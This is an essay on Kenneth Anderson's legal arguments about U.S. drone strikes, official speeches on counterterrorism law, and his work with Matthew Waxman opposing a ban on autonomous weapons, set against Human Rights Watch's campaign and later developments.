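By 2011, Anderson was best known for defending the use of drones. He had set out his position in May 2009 in "Targeted Killing in U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy and Law", a working paper for a joint project of Brookings, Georgetown University's law school and Hoover. Wittes reprinted it that year in a collection he edited, *Legislating the War on Terror*. When the paper appeared, the CIA was firing missiles from drones at suspected militants in Pakistan, and President Obama, four months into office, had continued the strikes. Anderson warned that the administration was coming to depend on targeted killing while the legal scope for it narrowed, because critics were challenging it publicly without a public response from the government.

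A state that kills someone abroad has to justify both using force on another country's territory and killing that particular person. In an armed conflict, the law of armed conflict settles the second point. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters because they are enemy fighters, even when asleep or in retreat, provided the attack respects distinction and proportionality. But fighting with a non-state group counts as an armed conflict only if the group is organised and the fighting reaches some intensity.

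Self-defence is a separate ground. The UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack, and the United States has long held that this right covers imminent attacks and attacks by terrorists when the state sheltering them cannot or will not stop them.

Anderson argued that the United States could strike in self-defence without claiming to be at war, if force was necessary and the strike met the customary standards of distinction and proportionality. This would allow it to strike, for example, a new group with no link to al-Qaeda that was planning an attack on an American city from a country at peace. The United States would not be in an armed conflict with such a group, and the law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 would not cover it. Anderson traced this position to a 1989 speech by Abraham Sofaer, then the State Department's legal adviser.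 He also wanted the government to defend the CIA's part in such operations, which rested on American statutes about covert action.

Anderson argued the case before a House subcommittee on 23 March and 28 April 2010, at the hearings *Rise of the Drones* and *Drones II*. He urged the administration to state its legal basis openly. States help to make customary law by declaring what they believe it permits, so by staying silent the United States gave up some influence over that law. Two days after the first hearing, Harold Koh, Sofaer's successor at the State Department, told a meeting of international lawyers that the strikes were lawful because the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, and also because of its right of self-defence. He did not mention the CIA.

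The most prominent objection came in May 2010 from Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Alston accepted that a state may target fighters in a real armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, he argued, human rights law applies, and officials may kill only when strictly necessary to save life from an imminent threat. A planned killing whose sole purpose is the target's death would almost never meet that test. He also argued that self-defence can excuse a breach of another state's sovereignty but cannot show that killing the individual was lawful. He warned that if many states claimed this broader right to self-defence, little would remain of the ban on using force. He added that the CIA's secrecy made it impossible to hold anyone to account.

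Anderson answered that the United States had never accepted that human rights treaties governed its operations abroad, and that states had long used force in self-defence without entering a war. Under Alston's standard, a government could not lawfully strike a terrorist whom no police force could reach. On accountability, Anderson relied on the president's duty to report covert action to congressional committees.

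Alston's argument about legal structure is stronger. A right to act on foreign soil does not by itself identify the people a state may kill there, and the customary standards Anderson used to identify them leave much to the judgment of the government doing the killing. But Anderson's account describes what the United States had done and said for decades. The disagreement mattered more for future enemies in countries without a war than for targets along the Afghan border, many of whom were also fighting American troops.

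### Wittes and *Speaking the Law*

Benjamin Wittes, a former editorial writer at *The Washington Post* and a senior fellow at Brookings, argued in *Law and the Long War* (2008) that Congress should write the rules for counterterrorism instead of leaving them to the president and the courts. In September 2010 he founded Lawfare with Goldsmith and Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas. Anderson wrote for the site and became its book review editor. Wittes (2012) explained in *Congratulations to Ken Anderson* that Lawfare would not review Anderson's own book because it did not assign reviews of its contributors' books, and he announced a podcast interview instead.

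Anderson and Wittes then examined the public statement of the law that Anderson had asked for in 2010. Hoover began publishing their book, *Speaking the Law*, in instalments in 2013 and released a complete edition in 2015. The book covers speeches by Obama and his senior officials, including Obama's at the National Archives in May 2009, Koh's in 2010, two by counterterrorism adviser John Brennan, and those by Attorney General Eric Holder, Defense Department general counsel Jeh Johnson and CIA general counsel Stephen Preston. Anderson and Wittes also devoted a chapter to Obama's May 2013 speech at the National Defense University, which he gave after the first instalment appeared.

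Speeches are an unusual source of law, but few other sources were available. The government kept its detailed legal opinions secret, and in December 2010 a federal judge dismissed a case about the planned killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen, without deciding whether the killing would be lawful. Anderson and Wittes therefore read the speeches together, as parts of one position on detention, interrogation, trial and targeted killing.

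The main elements were that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and its associates, that the conflict was not confined to Afghanistan, and that the United States could strike in another country if the government there consented or was unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. Holder added that an American citizen who was a senior al-Qaeda leader abroad could be killed only if the person posed an imminent threat, capture was infeasible, and the strike obeyed the law of armed conflict. He also said that the Constitution's guarantee of due process did not always require a court.

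Anderson and Wittes examined where the administration had been right and wrong, and ended by proposing reforms for both the executive and Congress. In their speeches, officials did not give a full public list of the groups they counted as associated forces or say how much evidence they needed before a strike. Unlike a statute, a speech also does not bind anyone, including the next president. In his 2013 address, Obama announced tighter limits on strikes and said he wanted eventually to repeal the 2001 authorisation. Wittes wrote in Lawfare that day that Obama was siding in public with the critics of his own policies while keeping the freedom to continue them.

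In their speeches, administration officials said least about the problem that had most concerned Anderson in 2009, the legal basis for strikes after the armed conflict with al-Qaeda ended. Johnson told the Oxford Union in November 2012 that al-Qaeda would one day be so weak that the conflict would be over, and that the police and intelligence services would then take the lead, with the armed forces in reserve. He did not explain in any detail what law would govern a strike after that. Anderson's answer was self-defence, but the administration had rested most of its public case on the armed conflict.

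## Autonomous weapons: work with Matthew Waxman and the dispute with Human Rights Watch

Anderson's other co-author from the Hoover task force, Matthew Waxman, is a former US national security official who teaches at Columbia Law School and chairs its national security law programme. He and Anderson began writing about autonomous weapons in early 2012. In the drone strikes that Anderson had defended, a remote operator decided when to fire. Anderson and Waxman asked what the law should require once no person made that decision.

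### The papers

They presented their first paper, *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (Anderson and Waxman, 2012), to the task force and circulated a draft dated 5 April 2012. *Policy Review* published it that December. The dispute had begun in November, when *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, a report Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Within days, the US Defense Department issued a directive allowing such weapons subject to special review. In *Readings*, Wittes (2012) recommended the Anderson and Waxman paper to Lawfare's readers, having already cited it in his criticism of the Human Rights Watch report.

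Anderson explained in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2013) that the first paper had said little about a ban because there was no Human Rights Watch campaign to answer at the time. He also announced a longer essay with the same title, which Hoover published that April. In that essay, he and Waxman answered the campaign directly. An opinion piece in *The Wall Street Journal* followed in November 2013, and they also wrote for *The New Republic*.

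Anderson and Waxman wrote a law journal article, *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014), with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department. In 2016 Anderson wrote alone, comparing autonomous weapons with cyber-weapons. He and Waxman then wrote an Oxford handbook chapter, *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (Anderson and Waxman, 2017).

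### Autonomy in small steps

Anderson and Waxman expected weapons to become autonomous gradually. Civilian companies were already developing sensors and software for self-driving cars and surgical robots, and armies would borrow them. Autonomy also appealed to armies because the faster system usually wins, machines spare soldiers' lives, and an enemy can jam or hack the radio link between a weapon and its operator. One way to avoid jamming is to cut the link and let the weapon follow its own programming.

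An imaginary warship's missile defence can illustrate the stages Anderson and Waxman describe. In the first version, the radar finds an incoming missile and a sailor decides whether to fire. Missiles get faster, so the navy changes the software to fire unless the sailor stops it. A later upgrade handles a dozen missiles at once, and the sailor still has a veto but only a second or two for each missile, too little time to use it sensibly. Finally, the navy lets the system fire at small boats too, and requires it to get permission only when it detects civilians nearby.

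It is hard to say which upgrade made this an autonomous weapon. The second upgrade, which handled a dozen missiles at once, left the sailor's formal role unchanged but took away most of the real control that came with it. Real systems already cover part of this range. Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system, has four levels of human control, and at the last it fires without any human action.

The upgrade that added boats as targets matters most in law. Over open sea, a system that shoots only at missiles hardly has to tell civilians from combatants, and the main danger to bystanders is falling debris. Once it can fire at boats, it must distinguish a fishing crew from an attacker. The example supports Anderson and Waxman's view that lawyers should ask where a weapon will operate and what it will shoot at, as well as how much a human does.

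Anderson (2016), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, also noted that a system can be autonomous in one function and not in another. It might choose missiles as targets but not people, or work alone in clear weather but not in rain.

### What existing law requires

Anderson and Waxman thought that existing law already applied to autonomous weapons and that many people wrongly assumed otherwise. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state developing a weapon to check whether using it would be unlawful. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both have long conducted such reviews. American military lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s.

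A weapon is unlawful in itself if it is indiscriminate by nature, causes combatants unnecessary suffering, or has effects that nobody can control, as a biological weapon does. Anderson and colleagues argued that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful on any of these grounds. An autonomous weapon is not indiscriminate by nature if it has reliable enough information to strike a lawful target.

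Some critics might answer that a machine whose decisions nobody can fully predict is uncontrollable by definition. The three men replied that the rule concerns a weapon's effects, not the weapon. This distinction is weak, because if nobody can predict which target a machine will choose, nobody can predict whom it will hurt. They gave a better answer elsewhere in the article, arguing that commanders must know a system's limits and keep it out of situations it was not built for.

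A lawful weapon may still be unlawful to use in some places. An autonomous fighter aircraft might be lawful over the open ocean, where there are no civilians, but unlawful over a city. Anderson and Waxman accepted that it would be a long time before a weapon could be programmed to judge proportionality in a city. A programmer would have to put values on civilian lives and military advantage, which even experienced lawyers have no agreed formula for comparing. They thought early systems could avoid the problem by following stricter rules than the law requires, such as never firing if anyone is within a set distance of the target.

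### The case against a ban

Anderson and Waxman's first objection to a ban was that nobody could define what it covered. A system with a human override is nearly the same machine as one without, and an army could turn one into the other by changing the software. An inspector would also need to know how the army trained its operators and how much time those operators had to intervene. Anderson and Waxman contrasted this with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, where everyone agrees on what is ultimately forbidden and the hard part is controlling ingredients that also have peaceful uses.

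This objection is weaker than it looks, because Anderson and Waxman wanted special scrutiny for systems that select and attack targets on their own, and someone would have to decide which systems those are. A mistake does less harm when it leads to an extra review instead of a ban, but the line is just as hard to draw. Anderson's point about separate functions also suggests a narrower treaty, which might forbid machines to choose people as targets but still allow missile defence. Anderson and colleagues had raised a difficulty for such a rule, since an attack on a tank is also an attack on its crew, but negotiators could settle that case in the treaty's text.

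They also doubted that a ban would work. The states most eager to build such weapons would be the least likely to join or comply, and would gain an advantage over those that did. Unlawful systems are easier to build than lawful ones, because a weapon that returns fire with no regard for civilians needs far less engineering than one that can tell civilians from attackers.

Finally, a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger or exhaustion, and a machine feels none of these. It can also take more risk before firing, because losing it matters less. Anderson and his co-authors gave an example from Libya in 2011, where NATO's piloted aircraft reportedly could not act fast enough or stay overhead long enough to accurately hit vehicles moving among civilians. NATO asked the United States for armed drones. The example shows that faster targeting can be more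 precise, but human operators controlled those drones, so it is weak evidence about autonomy. In *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, Anderson and Waxman conceded that nobody knew how large the benefits would be, and thought it especially wrong to ban research before finding out.

### Reviews, national policy and shared norms

Anderson and Waxman wanted lawyers to work with engineers from the start of a weapon's design, because by the time a finished weapon reaches a legal review, the government has spent too much on it to abandon it easily, and the review may only serve to justify it. Under their proposal, the United States would then publish its standards and review procedures, though not its test results, and persuade allies to adopt similar ones. Common expectations could later support export controls. In 2010, Anderson had asked for the same openness about drone strikes.

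In 2013 Anderson and Waxman called hopes for a treaty to regulate or prohibit these weapons misguided. Their 2014 article with Reisner was more accommodating, saying that some international instrument was "probably needed eventually", and proposed work at three levels at once. States would agree that existing law applied and might add common requirements, such as an emergency off switch or minimum standards for sensors. Each government would write its own policy, and arms makers and armed forces would turn the rules into engineering tests and operating procedures. They suggested the *Tallinn Manual* as a model. In it, experts convened by a NATO centre set out how existing law applies to cyber warfare, though Anderson, Reisner and Waxman wanted governments to take a more direct part.

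This plan is weak because it relies on governments to police themselves. A state that ignores the law of armed conflict will not conduct an honest review, and other states cannot check it. Anderson and Waxman made the same complaint about bans, but a treaty can at least provide for inspections.

### The dispute over *Losing Humanity*

Anderson's former employer, Human Rights Watch, was on the other side of the dispute. Stephen Goose, who had run the Arms Project's Washington office under Anderson, directed its Arms Division when he addressed the first UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Human Rights Watch was also central to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs modelled on the landmine campaign.

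*Losing Humanity* called for a ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Its definition included weapons with a human supervisor if the supervision was too limited to matter. That covers the case of a sailor who has two seconds to use a veto, but read literally, the definition could also include missile defences that navies already depend on.

Human Rights Watch concluded that such robots "would appear to be incapable of abiding by key principles" of the law, including distinction and proportionality. Schmitt (2013), a scholar of the law of armed conflict, objected that the report confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful ones. Anderson objected mainly to the prediction, asking in The Volokh Conspiracy how a human rights organisation could know what machines would be unable to do in fifty or two hundred years. He made the finding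 sound more absolute than it was, since Human Rights Watch had described it as an initial evaluation. But he was right that an indefinite ban needs a stronger basis than the limits of current technology. Machines can now do many things that looked out of reach in 2012, though this does not show that any of them can assess proportionality in a crowded city.

Human Rights Watch also argued that machines lack the compassion that can stop a soldier from killing. Anderson found this odd from an organisation that spent so much time documenting what soldiers do to civilians. He had done such work himself at Koreme, where compassion did not stop soldiers from killing a line of men on orders. Koreme gives his argument little support, however, since a robot would have carried out the same order. Autonomy could reduce killings caused by panic or error, but not those a government intends.

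Some supporters of a ban held that it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, however well it performs. Anderson debated this with the philosopher Peter Asaro, and answered that the moral question is whether the attacker obeys the laws of war. He said that whether the attacker is a human or a machine was only the "package". Anderson and Waxman later allowed that a death decided by a machine might diminish the victim's dignity, but thought that saving lives should come first if machines clearly killed fewer people. Better machines would not settle this disagreement, because it is over how much weight to give the dignity of the person killed.

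Goose and others at the 2014 meeting proposed a rule requiring "meaningful human control" over weapons. Anderson thought it either repeated existing law or, if it demanded a human regardless of the results, contradicted a body of law meant to protect people from harm. A human may also add little protection. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner. Anderson and Waxman, who dated the event to the early 1980s, cited it as a case of sailors trusting a mistaken identification by the semi-automated Aegis system. The case doesn't support relying on the machine's judgment either.

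The two sides also disagreed about accountability. Human Rights Watch argued that if a robot commits what would be a war crime, the soldier may not have understood it, the programmer never intended the killing, and no court can punish the robot. Anderson and Waxman replied that criminal trials are only one way to enforce the law, and that the law protects people best when it binds a whole side through its planning, its rules of engagement and pressure from other states. They added that code would record value judgments that now stay in a commander's head, which might expose them to closer scrutiny. Anderson also pointed out that armies already divide responsibility among many specialists. That is already a problem, and autonomy could make it worse. Pressure from other states is also a poor substitute for a trial when the offending government is powerful or has powerful allies.

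Critics also feared that wars with fewer casualties would be easier to start. Anderson and Waxman considered it immoral to reject a weapon for this reason, because doing so leaves soldiers and civilians in danger in order to restrain politicians. They noted that people had made the same objection to high-altitude bombing and drones.

Goose argued during the landmine campaign that a flat ban is easier to monitor than a set of restrictions and stigmatises anyone who breaks it. The point about stigma applies to autonomous weapons better than the point about monitoring, because an investigator can recognise a mine but cannot tell from a drone's wreckage whether a human approved its last attack.

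Anderson stayed in touch with Human Rights Watch during the dispute. Its staff told him that they did not want people to read the call to ban "development" in an extreme way, and encouraged him to say so publicly. He advised them to put the limits in writing. He also suggested that they stop predicting what machines could never do and argue instead that the likely harms were bad enough to justify a ban now. He thought this argument was more defensible but still wrong.

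### Why landmines were different

Some supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons compared them to landmines, which also attack without a human decision at the moment of firing. The British NGO Article 36 argued that the two were morally equivalent and that governments should ban both for the same reason. Anderson and Waxman thought the campaign had mistakenly concluded from the landmine ban that any weapon is wrong if no human aims it when it fires.

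Anderson gave his fullest explanation of how mines differ from autonomous weapons in 2016. He argued that nobody can aim a mine in the sense the law requires, because it reacts to a footstep and does not select among possible targets. Autonomous weapons do make that selection, and the worry is that they will do so less well than their makers promise and that soldiers will trust them too much. On this view, lawyers can condemn mines as a class but must test each autonomous weapon individually.

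The distinction is consistent with Human Rights Watch's argument in the 1990s that a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. The comparison still has force, because a crude robot that fires at anything warm would be no better than a mine. The distinction also leaves out the practical arguments. Anderson's own draft protocol with Monica Schurtman would have banned even mines that destroyed themselves after a time. Several of his later objections to a ban, such as the refusal of major military powers to join, also applied to the Ottawa Convention. In the Hoover essay, he and Waxman called that treaty "very much the exception rather than the rule".

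Another exception is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments adopted before any army had deployed them. Anderson and Waxman attributed that success largely to military officers, who disliked the weapon. The weapon was also easy to define, as a laser designed to blind people. Armies have much more use for autonomy, and no single purpose defines it.

In 2016 Anderson asked why governments were in such a hurry over autonomous weapons when they showed little interest in a treaty on cyber-weapons, which already existed and could spread out of control. One answer is that governments can agree on a ban more easily before their armed forces depend on the weapon, as they did with blinding lasers.

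### Events since the last paper

The 2017 chapter is the latest of these statements of Anderson's position. Anderson and Waxman dated it 28 February 2017 and last revised it on 14 July, years before the events by which we can now judge it.

Reports from Ukraine describe autonomous weapons killing people. If they are accurate, they support the prediction that armies would adopt autonomy under the pressure of war. In 2012 Anderson and Waxman named jamming as one cause of this adoption, and both sides in Ukraine use it heavily. The reports fit less well with Anderson's assurance in 2013 that autonomy was mostly about machines fighting machines, and that the Pentagon had no practical reason in the foreseeable future to want weapons that raised the deeper moral questions. Most of his case against a ban depends on the claim that such weapons harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, and the reports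 do not show whether this is true.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years over a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Anderson and Waxman expected roughly this resistance from major military powers. The text would fit the international instrument they thought would eventually be needed if it mainly explained how existing law applies. They opposed the kind of treaty that would require human control over every attack or prohibit some autonomous weapons outright.
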